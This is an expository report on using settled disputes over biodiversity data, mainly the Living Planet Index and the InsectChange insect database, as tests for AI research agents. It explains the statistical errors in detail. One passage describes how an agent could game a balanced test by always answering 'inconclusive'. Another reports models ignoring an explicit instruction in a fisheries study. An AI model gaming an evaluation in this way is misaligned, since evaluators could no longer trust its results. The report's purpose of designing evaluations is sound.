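# Testing AI research agents against settled disputes over biodiversity data

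## AI research agents, biodiversity data and the idea of the test

An AI research agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that plans an analysis, writes and runs code, and reports a conclusion with little or no human help. Scientists now give these agents observational data, which researchers record without assigning conditions at random. Human scientists have often made mistakes with such data, and ecologists have argued publicly over some of theirs. In several disputes about trends in wildlife, insects or local species numbers, one group published a result and another traced part of it to a statistical error or faulty records. A tester can give an agent the data from one of these disputes and see whether it makes the same mistake.

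### From data file to conclusion

A person gives the agent a data file and a question in ordinary language. The agent writes a short program that opens the file and lists its columns, then infers what each column means from its name and any documentation that came with the file. It cleans the data by deciding which rows to drop, which categories to merge and how to handle missing values. It then picks a statistical model, writes code to fit it, and uses any error messages to revise the code until it works. Often it fits several models and compares them. Finally, it selects some of the results and writes a report based on them. The report includes a verdict, which is the conclusion in words, such as "populations are declining". A run is one complete, independent attempt at the task. Language models produce partly random output, so two runs on the same file can produce different results.

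Runs can diverge before the statistical analysis begins. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents re-ran a published survey analysis whose income variable used 999,996 to mean "no answer". The published paper did not document how that value was handled, or three similar choices. The agents had to guess, and the number of respondents in the analysis differed by up to about 1,000 between runs. The original program would have settled all four choices, but the agents did not have it.

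By late 2026 an agent can carry out the whole sequence quickly and cheaply. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyze four contested questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology, at roughly 15 minutes and $1.68 per analysis. *CamAgent* (2026) describes an agent for wildlife researchers that answers plain-language questions about footage from camera traps, which are automatic cameras triggered by passing animals. Its designers leave the final ecological inference to specialists, whereas a research agent in this report's sense also writes that inference.

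Code that runs can still support a wrong inference. Agents can make subtle inferential errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests, according to *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training them to do better. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that an agent that only analyses data can try many models on the same records without testing its hypothesis against new evidence, and that publishable claims may accumulate faster than scientists can check them.

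### Biodiversity time series

A biodiversity time series records which species observers found, and usually how many individuals of each, at several points in time. Dornelas, Magurran and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying temporal change in biodiversity*, use the example of a research site at Portal, Arizona, where ecologists followed a community of small rodents for 26 years. An analyst uses such records to compute a measure for each date, such as the abundance of one species, species richness (the number of species present) or evenness (how much a few species dominate the rest).

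Analysts can't go back and recount past populations, so they rely on the records that earlier observers left. Most series of counts have gaps, because a volunteer moved away or a grant ran out. They also contain zeros, which may mean that the species had gone or that the observer missed it. A percentage change from zero is also undefined. Long series come disproportionately from Europe and North America, and far more of them cover birds than beetles. The average across the available series can therefore differ considerably from the average across the living world.

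Methods also change while a series is running. Dornelas and colleagues list misidentified specimens, changes in scientific names and changes of instrument among the sources of error. They identify sampling effort as the most prevalent. People who search longer find more species, because the rare ones turn up late. Analysts can correct for this by rarefaction, which reduces every sample to the effort of the smallest one but discards information. Differences between places can also look like changes over time. Historical fishery records, for instance, may cover different waters in different decades because the fleet moved.

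An experiment would be the obvious remedy, but for most large-scale questions there isn't one. Gonzalez, Chase and O'Connor (2023), in *A framework for the detection and attribution of biodiversity change*, point out that experiments on the causes of biodiversity change are often unethical, expensive or impossible, so researchers often have to rely on repeated surveys of one or more sites. They separate detection, which is showing that a measure of biodiversity has changed relative to a baseline, from attribution, which is working out why. Even detection is difficult, because the analyst has to distinguish a real trend from one produced by errors of measurement or estimation, and a rate of change at one spatial scale may not hold at another.

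### Estimand, bias, uncertainty and non-independence

The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. Suppose one population grows from 1,000 animals to 1,100 while another shrinks from 10 to 5. The total number of animals rises by about 9%, but the populations shrink by 20% on average. Both figures are correct, and an analyst who does not state the estimand can report either as "the trend".

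Bias is a systematic gap between what a procedure estimates and the true value. If observers double their search time over twenty years, the species list will tend to grow even where the community has stayed the same, and adding more sites surveyed in the same way will not remove the bias. Uncertainty is the range of values compatible with the data. An estimate of −1% a year with an interval from −3% to +1% is compatible with both decline and growth.

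Records are non-independent when those close in time, place or ancestry tend to resemble one another, so that they carry less information than the same number of independent records. For example, some of the rodents in this year's count were also alive for last year's. Dornelas and colleagues show the effect on a fossil series of snail-shell sizes. They fitted a straight line twice, once assuming that the errors at successive dates were unrelated and once with a model in which each error depends on the one before. The two lines were identical, but the p-value, the probability of a trend at least that strong if there were really none, rose from 0.007 to 0.033. An analyst who ignores the dependence and checks only the slope will not notice the mistake, and in a series with a weaker trend the same correction could turn a "significant" decline into an inconclusive one.

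### How far ecologists disagree over the same data

Knowing how much competent analysts differ helps in judging whether an agent's analysis is wrong. In a many-analyst study, many analysts separately answer the same question from the same dataset. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study of this kind in ecology and evolutionary biology, with 174 teams, comprising 246 analysts, and two unpublished datasets. One dataset covered 3,720 blue tit chicks in an English wood, and teams used it to estimate how far competition with siblings affects nestling growth. The other covered 351 plots at 18 sites in Victoria, Australia, and teams used it to estimate how grass cover affects the number of young eucalyptus seedlings. The teams produced 141 usable effect estimates for the blue tits and 85 for the eucalypts.

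To compare results from different models, Gould and colleagues put them on a common scale. They used the t value of each regression coefficient and its degrees of freedom, df, to compute a correlation r = √(t² / (t² + df)), and gave r the sign of the original effect. They then applied Fisher's transformation, Zr = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). A Zr of zero means no relationship, and small values of Zr are close to r. The comparison included 131 of the usable effects for the blue tits and 79 for the eucalypts.

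The blue tit effects averaged −0.35, so chicks with more siblings grew less, but they ranged from −1.55 to 0.38. Thirteen were positive, two with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The eucalypt effects averaged −0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Fifteen were significantly negative and eleven significantly positive, and the most extreme, −4.47, corresponds to an almost perfect correlation. The large negative outliers came from analyses of small subsets of the plots or, in one case, from heavy averaging. Every team on a question started with the same data, so the spread comes from the analysts' choices.

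The teams' verdicts diverged as well. Gould and colleagues sorted them as follows, with "qualified" for conclusions that the team hedged or confined to certain circumstances:

| Verdict | Blue tit teams | Eucalyptus teams |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, without caveat | 37 | 6 |
| Negative, qualified | 27 | 12 |
| No effect, without caveat | 4 | 19 |
| No effect, qualified | 1 | 12 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |
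| Positive, qualified | 0 | 4 |
| Positive, without caveat | 0 | 2 |

There is little evidence that poor work explains the spread in results. Volunteer reviewers rated each team's methods, but neither their ratings nor the choice of variables explained which results were far from the average. The spread was about as wide among teams with a self-described expert. However, the reviewers hardly agreed with one another (their reliability was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is total agreement), and the project's leaders thought the reviewers had missed some flawed analyses, so bad analyses may account for part of the spread. The leaders thought the loosely worded questions were a more likely source. The question of how grass cover influences seedlings, for example, does not specify which quantity to estimate (the estimand), so teams that chose different estimands were in effect answering different questions.

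*Same data, different analysts* is a limited guide to wildlife trends, because its blue tit data come from an experiment in which researchers moved chicks between nests, and neither of its datasets is a long series of population counts. The study still rules out the simplest way of testing an agent, which would be to compare its answer with one published answer and count any difference as a failure. Whichever verdict in the table an agent reached on the eucalyptus data, at least two human teams had reached the same one.

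### A settled error as the yardstick

A dispute that ended by exposing an error gives a firmer standard. The tester gives an agent the original question and a dataset that scientists once analysed wrongly, then repeats the task over many runs. The tester counts how often the agent makes that specific error, not how often its answer differs from the published number. One candidate is the Living Planet Index, which tracks the average proportional change in monitored vertebrate populations since 1970 and has drawn sustained criticism on statistical grounds.

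An agent that repeats such an error may be showing inherited bias, which means that it makes the error because its training text, the sources it retrieves or the data it is working with contain the same error. Each of these three cases calls for a different remedy.

One problem is that a model trained on news reports and papers, which have repeated some headline declines thousands of times, may repeat the familiar conclusion even when the data file it is given supports a weaker one. Removing the species names and dates from the file might be enough to prevent this.

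An agent's reliance on a customary method is harder to correct. If most published trend analyses treat yearly counts as independent, an agent that follows common practice will do the same, even on data that nobody has analysed. Its arithmetic will be right, but its uncertainty interval will be too narrow. Hiding the origin of the data will not fix this, because the agent needs a different habit of analysis.

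The last way an agent can reach a false result is through defective data. For example, a database may list one site's counts in the wrong units or combine two surveys that used different traps. An agent with no memory of the dispute and excellent statistical habits can still report a false decline, because the error is already in the data. A careful human who trusted the file would make the same mistake. The remedy is to check the records against their original sources.

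The routes can act together, and an agent can also go wrong without inheriting an error, through an ordinary programming mistake. A further difficulty is that published corrections enter the training text too, so an agent may avoid an error because it remembers the correction. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Several models read a published paper on gesture recognition in which the training and test data were not independent, and every model identified the flaw. That was only one paper, though, and an agent that reliably finds faults in other people's finished analyses might still fail to avoid them in its own.

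### What researchers have and have not tested

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested AI agents on these biodiversity disputes. The nearest test in ecology concerns fisheries. *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026), a Seascapemodels blog post by one of the researchers, summarises the study, published in *Fish and Fisheries*. The researchers gave an agent program three tasks: relating fish abundance to coral habitat, fitting a growth curve, and calculating the catch a fishery can expect from each young fish that joins the stock. They tried four model versions, ran each task ten times and scored the output for accuracy, code and reporting.

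The instructions were several pages long, but for the coral task the researchers deliberately left out one standard step, a check for collinearity. Predictors are collinear when they rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The predictors in this task were strongly collinear, but none of the agents checked. The models ran without trouble and the results looked coherent. Human analysts make the same mistake. In the study by Gould and colleagues, the largest and smallest blue tit effects both came from one analyst, whose two models contained a pair of predictors with a correlation of 0.89.

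In the catch calculation, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the first age class even though the instructions told them not to. Seascapemodels attributes some of the agents' choices to a pull towards the customary method, the one most common in their training data. The experiment cannot confirm that, because it did not vary what the models had learned or retrieved. The agents also skipped the collinearity check, which fits this explanation poorly because the check is standard textbook practice. The models date from 2025, and a current one might do better.

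Experiments in other fields have compared many AI analysts on the same question, providing evidence on how much runs vary and how easily wording affects them. None of these experiments has tested whether an agent would repeat an error that scientists made and later exposed in biodiversity data, and traced the cause when it did. The ecological disputes and the experiments on AI analysts provide the parts for such a test, but any design that combines them is so far only a proposal.

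## Choosing a dispute and deciding what counts as settled

Many famous disputes are unsuitable for this experiment. As a proposed rule, a usable dispute needs public data, an error that anyone can demonstrate, a known direction for that error, and a dated turning point at which critics exposed it. The date matters because every language model's training text ends at a cutoff date. An agent whose cutoff falls before the turning point can't have learned the correction in training. If it avoids the error without searching the web, it did so by its own analysis or by luck.

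### What makes a dispute usable

Even when a database is public, a tester may not be able to get the exact data behind a dispute. The Living Planet Database, which holds the population counts behind the Living Planet Index, includes confidential records that outsiders can't download, and its curators keep revising the rest. In *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation in the Living Planet Index*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, the team behind the index, tried to rebuild the dataset that a group of critics had used. They ended up with 13 more species and 98 more populations because they didn't know when the critics had downloaded the data. Gaume and Desquilbet (2026), the main critics of InsectChange, a database of insect counts from around the world, describe an update to it in 2023 and the removal of three datasets in 2025. A tester should archive the exact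 file that contains the error, since a newer download may lack it.

A tester who knows the direction of an error knows which wrong answer to look for. If the error pushes estimates towards decline, twenty runs that all report too steep a decline point to that error. Wrong answers scattered on both sides of the truth look more like ordinary mistakes.

InsectChange has the longest series of dated events. In April 2020, van Klink, Bowler and colleagues published *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances*, a combined analysis of insect surveys based on these data. Desquilbet (2020) and nine co-authors criticised it that December, and a much longer critique followed in 2024. In January 2026, the journal *Science* attached a permanent expression of concern, a warning to readers short of retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Kicking the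 can down the road’*. A tester could compare models with cutoffs before and after each date.

Publication dates can be misleadingly late, though, because critics of both databases circulated preprints before their papers appeared, and a model may have trained on those preprints. Participants also disagree about when events happened. McRae and colleagues date the removal of one influential viper population from the index to 2020, whereas the critics say it came after their preprint. The safest date to use is that of the earliest public document containing the correction.

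### Four grades of claim

A dispute usually involves several claims, and a tester can classify each by what it would take to settle it. The tester can prove some claims by algebra or simulation and check others against source records. Other claims depend on a choice of estimand or inclusion rule, or remain open.

The insect analysis contains an error that can be proved by arithmetic, without any opinion about insects. Van Klink and colleagues added 1 to every measurement before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. In their 2024 comment *InsectChange*, Gaume and the economist Marion Desquilbet pointed out that the slope of a trend then depends on the unit of measurement. If insect biomass doubles from 1 gram to 2, the base-10 logarithm of the measurement plus 1 rises by 0.18, but with the same biomass recorded in milligrams, it rises by 0.30.

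The tester should check even simple arithmetic, because critics make mistakes too. In their reply to McRae and colleagues, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova describe miscounting two animals as three as an increase of one-third, when it is an increase of one-half. Their argument still holds, because miscounting two animals as one is a larger change on a logarithmic scale.

Simulations need more care, because their results depend on how the simulated world is set up. In 2021 a group led by Falko Buschke simulated populations that were as likely to gain a given number of animals as to lose it, and the Living Planet Index fell even though mean abundance held steady. The same three critics, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, had already objected in an earlier paper, *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (2024), that such populations drift apart in size and eventually all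 die out, so a falling index is correct. A simulation proves an error only if both sides accept that the simulated populations have the trend their makers intended.

Checkable claims can be tested against the original studies alone. Gaume found that the counts in 25 of the 165 InsectChange datasets did not match their sources. One series from a lake in Kazakhstan shows "insects" multiplying over almost a century, but Gaume and Desquilbet report that invasive shellfish made up as much as 95% of the biomass by the end. In BBC Science Focus' *A massive insect study may have made a huge mistake*, van Klink acknowledged that the data contain mistakes, "like there are mistakes everywhere".

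However, not all of the 553 problems Gaume counts are settled mistakes. She classes 153 as errors, 40 as inconsistencies, 81 as information gaps and 279 as methodological issues. Many of the methodological issues concern which studies belong in the database.

Arguments about what belongs in a dataset depend on a choice, such as whether to keep sparse population series. McRae and colleagues keep series with as few as two counts, because the stricter filtering their critics prefer would remove 79% of the land populations from the Neotropics (South and Central America and the Caribbean). Storch and colleagues would drop the sparsest series, because counting errors in them can produce false declines, but they concede that this is "probably a matter of taste". Other disagreements are about the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022) argue in *The Living Planet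 Index does not measure abundance* that the index, which averages proportional changes, doesn't measure changes in abundance.

Only claims that can be proved or checked have a right answer. Two people who disagree about the state of wildlife will still get the same result when they redo a calculation or look up a source. They may never agree about short time series, and a tester who marked one option wrong would be measuring whether the agent shares the tester's preferences. On such points, the agent should earn credit for stating which estimand it used, what it left out, and how much the result changes under the alternative. Both sides of the Living Planet dispute make similar requests. McRae and colleagues want the index's sensitivities presented openly, and Toszogyova and colleagues want its makers to run it under the full range of reliable alternatives.

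A multiverse analysis runs every defensible version of an analysis, but choosing among those versions is still a judgment. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about a paper she co-wrote, warns that a multiverse can't support inference when its analyses estimate different quantities. She also sees no reason why experts should agree more easily on a set of analyses than on a single one. A tester therefore can't assume that the most common result is right. An agent that discloses its choices can also still make a provable error, such as adding 1 to measurements in mixed units.

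The largest questions are still open. Storch and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether vertebrates are declining less steeply than the index indicates, and McRae and colleagues say that no benchmark exists for checking the index. No verdict on an open claim should count as right, but an agent that presents one as established has overstated its evidence.

### Four candidate disputes

Two more candidates concern how analysts model their records. *Revealing uncertainty in the status of biodiversity change* (Johnson, Beckerman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ten open datasets and found that the usual models make average trends look far more certain than they are. *Biodiversity time series are biased towards increasing species richness in changing environments* (Kuczynski, Ontiveros and Hillebrand, 2023) argued that a site can gain species for a while even when arrivals and extinctions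 balance in the long run, because new species arrive early and declining species linger. A flat trend in species richness may therefore hide a loss.

| | Living Planet Index | Ten abundance datasets | InsectChange | Species richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main critique | Toszogyova and colleagues, June 2024 | Johnson and colleagues, March 2024 | Desquilbet, December 2020; Gaume, 2024 | Kuczynski and colleagues, June 2023 |
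| Alleged error | Decline too steep | Too much certainty, in either direction | Decline too shallow, or a false increase | Hidden loss read as "no change" |
| Provable | Late zeros pull the index down in simulated stable populations | Ignoring positive correlation between trends makes the interval around their average too narrow | Adding 1 before taking logarithms ties slopes to units | Richness can rise while arrivals and extinctions balance in the long run |
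| Checkable | Whether two series count the same animals | Whether one population appears in two datasets | Reversed counts; snails and worms recorded as insects | Whether search effort changed during a series |
| Depends on a choice | Short series, weighting, treatment of zeros | Which series and species to keep | Whether disturbed sites belong | Whether non-native arrivals count |
| Open | True global trend | True average trend in each dataset | True global trend | Which real communities behave like the simulated ones |

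A single argument can include both claims that anyone can check and claims that depend on a choice. Gaume traced 88 of the 165 insect datasets to experiments or strongly disturbed settings. Gaume counts 14 of these as controlled experiments, which can be checked, and the two sides nearly agree on that number. In an email to Retraction Watch, van Klink (2026) put the number of studies with sites that researchers had altered themselves at perhaps ten. The other 74 datasets come from natural experiments and major disturbances, and judging them depends on a choice about which places are representative. Van Klink gives the example of a lake that mussels have invaded, and asks who can say which place is the most representative one to monitor.

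Species richness is the weakest candidate. The simulated fish communities gained species but the simulated bird communities did not, so the right baseline differs between groups. Kuczynski and colleagues also conclude that real European fish communities gained species more slowly than their balanced model predicts, but the slopes they report, 0.02 for the real fish and 0.004 for the simulated ones, appear to show the opposite. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, a tester can use only the general claim that zero is not always the right baseline. That claim still affects how to read a review by McGill, Antão and colleagues, who found that changes in local biodiversity tend to centre on zero.

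### Errors in both directions

The set of disputes must also be balanced, so that an agent biased in one direction can't pass all of them. Critics say the Living Planet Index exaggerates decline and the insect database understates it. An agent that has learned from years of alarming headlines to always answer "decline" would do well on the insects without noticing a single faulty record, but would fail on stable vertebrate populations that only appear to shrink. An agent that always plays down losses would do well on the vertebrates and fail on the insects.

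Freshwater insects suit this purpose better than land insects. Van Klink and colleagues estimated that insects were declining by about 9% per decade on land and increasing by about 11% per decade in fresh water. The critics think the decline on land is steeper, so the verdict there is "decline" with or without the error, and the tester would have to compare the sizes of the declines. In fresh water, the error can reverse the verdict. Gaume could separate insects from other invertebrates in seven datasets, three of which recorded biomass. In those three, total invertebrate biomass rose while insect biomass tended to fall, though not significantly.

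The direction of the error is less certain for the whole database than for those few datasets. Van Klink says that a 2024 paper, which excluded the experimental plots and added newer data, found slightly steeper declines on land, and he attributes the difference to the newer data. He also complains that nobody has published a counter-analysis with different inclusion rules. A tester should therefore record the direction of error separately for each claim.

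An agent could also game a balanced set by always answering "inconclusive". That answer would be right for the ten abundance datasets, where Johnson and colleagues found significant trends in eight under the simplest model and in none under the fullest. Testers can add simulated data with a strong built-in trend so that this agent fails too.

### Whether scientific disputes ever end

The obvious objection to the plan is that scientific disputes are rarely resolved. McRae and colleagues have kept their original protocol despite the criticism. Gaume and Desquilbet want *Science* to retract the insect analysis, while van Klink rejects even the expression of concern. Critics also disagree with one another. Toszogyova and colleagues, for example, defend the index's averaging method against Puurtinen and colleagues. Critiques can also be wrong. A 2020 reanalysis of the Living Planet data found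 no overall trend in 98.6% of vertebrate populations, but Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, argued that the reanalysis's method would also have failed to detect global warming. A tester who assumed the critics were right would build any mistakes they had made into the test.

Grading single claims avoids having to name a winner. For example, the two camps still disagree about how to treat zeros in the Living Planet Index, but when McRae and colleagues removed the zeros themselves, they too got a shallower decline. In *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues then inserted zeros into simulated populations with no trend, at the positions where the real database has them, and the index began to fall after 1980. Three members of the index's own team co-wrote that paper.

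That result can go into the answer key, which is written before any run and sets out which conclusions and methods count as right, wrong or defensible. The key has to word the result exactly, because the simulated decline is false if the populations were stable and observers missed the animals, but partly real where a zero records a local extinction. The key also has to specify the software settings. By default, the index's code limits any yearly change to a factor of ten. The critics had switched this limit off, which McRae and colleagues calculate enlarged the effect of the critics' changes by 9%.

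Before the first run, the tester could ask one person from each camp to grade the claims independently, and count a claim as provable or checkable only if both agree that it is. The claims that remain will probably be few and technical. An agent could get all of them right and still be wrong about whether the world's wildlife is declining, but nobody yet has the data to check that answer.

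## The Living Planet Index: how it is computed and what is wrong with it

Monitored vertebrate populations declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (October 2026). Scientists at the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculate the figure, and WWF, a conservation organisation, publishes it every two years. The latest edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. A population here means the animals of one species monitored in one place.

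The 73% is an average of proportional changes. It isn't the share of animals lost, the share of species in decline or a count of extinctions (Ritchie 2026, *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*). Half of the populations declined, 43% increased and 7% were stable. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022, last updated in October 2026) gives the example of two black rhino populations. Between 1980 and 2017, the population in Tanzania fell from 3,795 to 160, while the one in Botswana rose from 30 to 50. Together the two countries lost 95% of their rhinos. The index would instead take the ratio of 2017 to 1980 numbers for each population and calculate the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ratios), which gives a decline of about 74%. A reader couldn't tell from either number that the rhinos in Botswana are recovering.

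### From counts to an index

*LPR 2024 Technical Supplement* (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024) describes ZSL's method. The 2024 steps probably still apply, because Ritchie attributes the differences between recent editions to new data, including 14% more African populations, and mentions no change to the calculation since 2024, when ZSL dropped non-native species.

The ZSL team first removes surveys that overlap with others of the same species, to avoid counting the same animals twice. It also removes any single population that noticeably shifts a regional or global trend. The program then calculates the index in five steps.

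1. If a series contains a zero, the program adds a constant to every count in it: N′ = N + 0.01m, where m is the mean of the non-zero counts.
2. If a series has six or more counts, the program fits a smooth curve (a generalised additive model) to their logarithms and takes each year's value from the curve. For shorter series, and where the curve fits badly, it keeps the counts and fills the gaps at a constant proportional rate. A missing year i between counts in years p and s gets the value N(i) = N(p) × (N(s) / N(p))^((i − p) / (s − p)).
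3. For each pair of consecutive years, it computes the change λ = log₁₀(N(t+1) / N(t)). It caps λ at 1 and −1, which limits any yearly change to a factor of ten.
4. It averages λ over the populations of each species in a region, then over the species in each group, such as birds. It combines the groups into regions and the regions into land, freshwater and marine indices, weighting each group and region by its number of known species. The plain average of the three is the global change for that year, Λ(t).
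5. It sets the index to 1 in 1970 and chains the years together: I(t+1) = I(t) × 10^Λ(t).

The average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the final index is the product of each year's geometric mean ratio since 1970. ZSL also smooths the index for the published graph with a three-year running average, but leaves the first and last values unchanged.

The team estimates uncertainty by resampling the species at random many times and recalculating the index each time. In 2024, when the headline decline was also 73%, the 95% interval ran from 67% to 78%. That range reflects the uncertainty from which species happen to be in the database, but not the much larger uncertainty about the steps used to calculate the index.

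An agent could use ZSL's free software package, rlpi, or write its own code from the published papers, but either route can introduce errors. Toszogyova and colleagues, the index's main critics, found mistakes in the package that hardly affect the global index but are noticeable in results for a single region or group. An agent that works from a single paper could leave out steps, because ZSL had described the method across several publications, as McRae and colleagues acknowledge.

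### Zeros at the end of a series

The program adds a constant to each count because zero has no logarithm. For example, a population might have counts of 20, 10 and 0 in consecutive years. The non-zero counts average 15, so the constant is 0.15 and the series becomes 20.15, 10.15 and 0.15. Without the cap, the total change is log₁₀(0.15 / 20.15), or about −2.13, a fall to less than 1% of the starting value. A doubling adds 0.30, so in a plain average about seven other populations would have to double to offset this decline.

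The size of that fall depends heavily on the constant. The change would be −1.16 if ZSL had chosen 10% of the mean, and −3.13 if it had chosen 0.1%. Counting animals cannot determine which constant is right, because the true ratio is zero.

The cap changes the second year's fall in this example from −1.83 to −1, which brings the total to about −1.30, or a little over four halvings. For this reason McRae and colleagues reject the critics' description of a zero as a hundredfold fall. But the cap only limits change within one year. If the same three counts came five years apart, the program would spread the last fall over five steps of about −0.37. None of them would reach the cap, so the full −2.13 would enter the index.

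A series running the other way, 0, 10, 20, gives +2.13. Adding the constant therefore exaggerates arrivals as much as disappearances, and zeros scattered evenly through the data would make the index noisier without biasing it. The bias arises because more series end in zero than begin with it, as Toszogyova and colleagues found. People rarely start counting a species where there are none, but they often keep counting after the last one has gone. Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the number of zeros in the database also grows over the decades, to a peak of 3,401 in 2013.

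A zero in the middle of a series distorts the index less than one at either end, because the false crash and false recovery largely cancel. When McRae and colleagues removed only the middle zeros, the index rose somewhat, but less than when they removed the zeros at the ends.

When Toszogyova and colleagues removed every zero, the final global index rose from 0.33 to 0.52. The land index rose from 0.37 to 0.71 and the freshwater index from 0.18 to 0.37, while the marine index barely changed.

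McRae and colleagues argue against deleting zeros because some are real local extinctions, and the original sources often don't identify which. They suggest that a future version might keep zeros at the end of a series, particularly several in a row, and treat others as missing. The team behind Canada's version of the index was able to inspect every series, and treated all zeros as missing because it judged them to be missed observations. Even so, *Navigating methodological decisions*, a study of the Canadian index, reports no clear consensus on the best method.

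Storch and colleagues reply that telling real zeros from false ones wouldn't help. They argue that no zero belongs in an index built from ratios, that the cap only adds another artificial number, and that analysts should report extinctions separately. Their argument about ratios is sound, but deleting zeros also distorts the result. Without its zero, the series 20, 10, 0 becomes 20, 10, so a population that may have died out enters the index as one that halved. Unless the analyst reports extinctions separately, the result omits the worst losses.

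The two groups also disagree about whether the critics reproduced the index correctly. Storch and colleagues maintain that they followed all the published steps, while McRae and colleagues say that they left out the cap and the removal of overlapping surveys. They also say that the critics had no need to split a series in two wherever they deleted a zero from its middle. McRae and colleagues reran the calculation in 14 ways, including these:

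| Version of the calculation | Index in 2016 (1970 = 1) | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Published method, overlapping surveys removed | 0.37 | 63% |
| Zeros deleted, series split | 0.64 | 36% |
| Zeros deleted, series not split | 0.62 | 38% |
| Zeros deleted, series split, at least five counts required | 0.84 | 16% |
| Zeros deleted, series not split, at least five counts required | 0.75 | 25% |
| As the previous row, with the cap on and overlapping surveys removed | 0.71 | 29% |

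Storch and colleagues say that splitting a series makes no difference because the index only compares consecutive years. The second and third rows come close to confirming this. But splitting does matter when the analyst also requires at least five counts, because many of the fragments are too short to be kept. The omitted steps explain part of the critics' result, but even with those steps restored and the series left whole, deleting zeros and sparse series cuts the decline from 63% to 29%.

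### A group with one population in it

Suppose one group contains a single population, which halves, and another contains 99 stable populations. If the groups have equal weight, the average logarithmic change is half of log₁₀(0.5), and the index falls from 1 to 0.71. If every population has equal weight instead, the index falls only to 0.99.

The real weights are based on the number of described species. In the land index for the Neotropics, for example, reptiles and amphibians have a weight of 0.484, birds 0.387 and mammals 0.127. The weights are meant to correct for a database that contains too many birds and mammals from Europe and North America. For 1970 to 2012, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, reported a decline of 58% with the weights and 20% without them.

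Whether to weight the data depends on which average the analyst wants to estimate. An analyst estimating the average over the world's vertebrate species has good reason to give a tropical frog more weight than another British songbird, but this reason doesn't apply to an average over monitored populations. Weighting can't make up for missing data, however. Where a heavily weighted group has few time series, those few represent thousands of species.

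Toszogyova and colleagues found an extreme case in the land index for the Palearctic, which covers Europe and northern Asia. From 1974 to 1977, the index's only data on reptiles and amphibians there came from one declining population of vipers. When they removed those four records, the region's final index went from 0.826 to 1.721, so a 17% decline became a 72% increase. Reptiles and amphibians have a weight of 0.316 in that region. If one population carries all of that weight, a tenfold fall in it divides the index by 10^0.316, or about 2.1, which is enough to account for the difference.

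ZSL no longer uses the viper series, and McRae and colleagues object that the example could mislead readers about the published index. They recalculate the index leaving out one population or species at a time and exclude any with too much influence. Storch and colleagues welcome this but point out that some other thinly covered group will always remain, especially in regional indices. The viper series moved the index for all land vertebrates by only about 3 percentage points, half as much as changing how many regions and groups the analyst distinguishes.

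The order of rises and falls doesn't affect the index's final value, contrary to the same critics' claim that an early fall tends to prevent a later rise. The final value is a product, so a halving in 1975 and a doubling in 2015 cancel exactly, as they would in the opposite order. Changes in a low index do look small on a linear axis, which is why ZSL switched to a logarithmic one in 2024. Early years can still matter more because they contain fewer populations. McRae and colleagues tested this by starting the global index in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and found declines of between 2.5% and 2.8% a year each time. Sparse data from the 1970s therefore can't explain the global decline, though they can distort a regional one.

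### Whether a few steep declines drive the average

A geometric mean is sensitive to extreme falls. Our World in Data calculates that if nine populations stay the same and one falls by 99%, the index falls by 37%. Without that one population, the index doesn't fall at all.

In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues, including a member of the ZSL team, showed a similar effect in the real data. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, they removed the populations with the steepest declines, fewer than 3% of the total, and the global trend became an increase. Their own statistical model separated clusters of extreme decline from the other populations and found no overall trend in the latter. They concluded that conservationists should look for the clusters and stop relying on one global average.

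Removing only the steepest declines is bound to raise the average, so a test that does this shows where the decline is concentrated but not that it is false. ZSL's own test removes the steepest declines and the steepest increases together. In the 2026 edition, removing the most extreme 2.5% or 5% of populations changed the result by a few percentage points, and removing the most extreme 10% reduced the decline from 73% to 64%. Some of that reduction occurs because the steepest declines are larger than the steepest increases and often belong to heavily weighted groups.

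Loreau and colleagues objected that the 2020 method would also have missed global warming, which is a criticism of the model and not of the arithmetic of removing extreme populations. Toszogyova and colleagues cite the published reply from Leung's group for a separate observation, that series with few counts tend to decline more than others. This tendency matters more than the outliers do, but it doesn't settle whether the model can detect a widespread, moderate decline. A tester can use the index's sensitivity to extreme populations as a provable claim. The statement that most vertebrates show no trend depends on the disputed model, so it should stay out of the answer key.

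### Random fluctuation

If one population of 100 animals grows to 150 and another shrinks from 100 to 50, the total stays at 200, but the index falls to the square root of 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.87. If the second population shrinks only to 67, the index stays at 1, although the total rises to 217. Puurtinen and colleagues base their objection on this mismatch. Toszogyova and colleagues answer that populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so a halving should cancel a doubling. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* adds the practical reason that the geometric mean responds early to the declines that precede a local extinction.

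Whether chance alone makes the index fall depends on how the populations fluctuate. Suppose first that a population varies around a constant level, with each year's count drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected value of log N is then the same every year, so the expected change is zero. This holds however skewed the distribution is, and whether the variation comes from real changes in the population or from counting errors.

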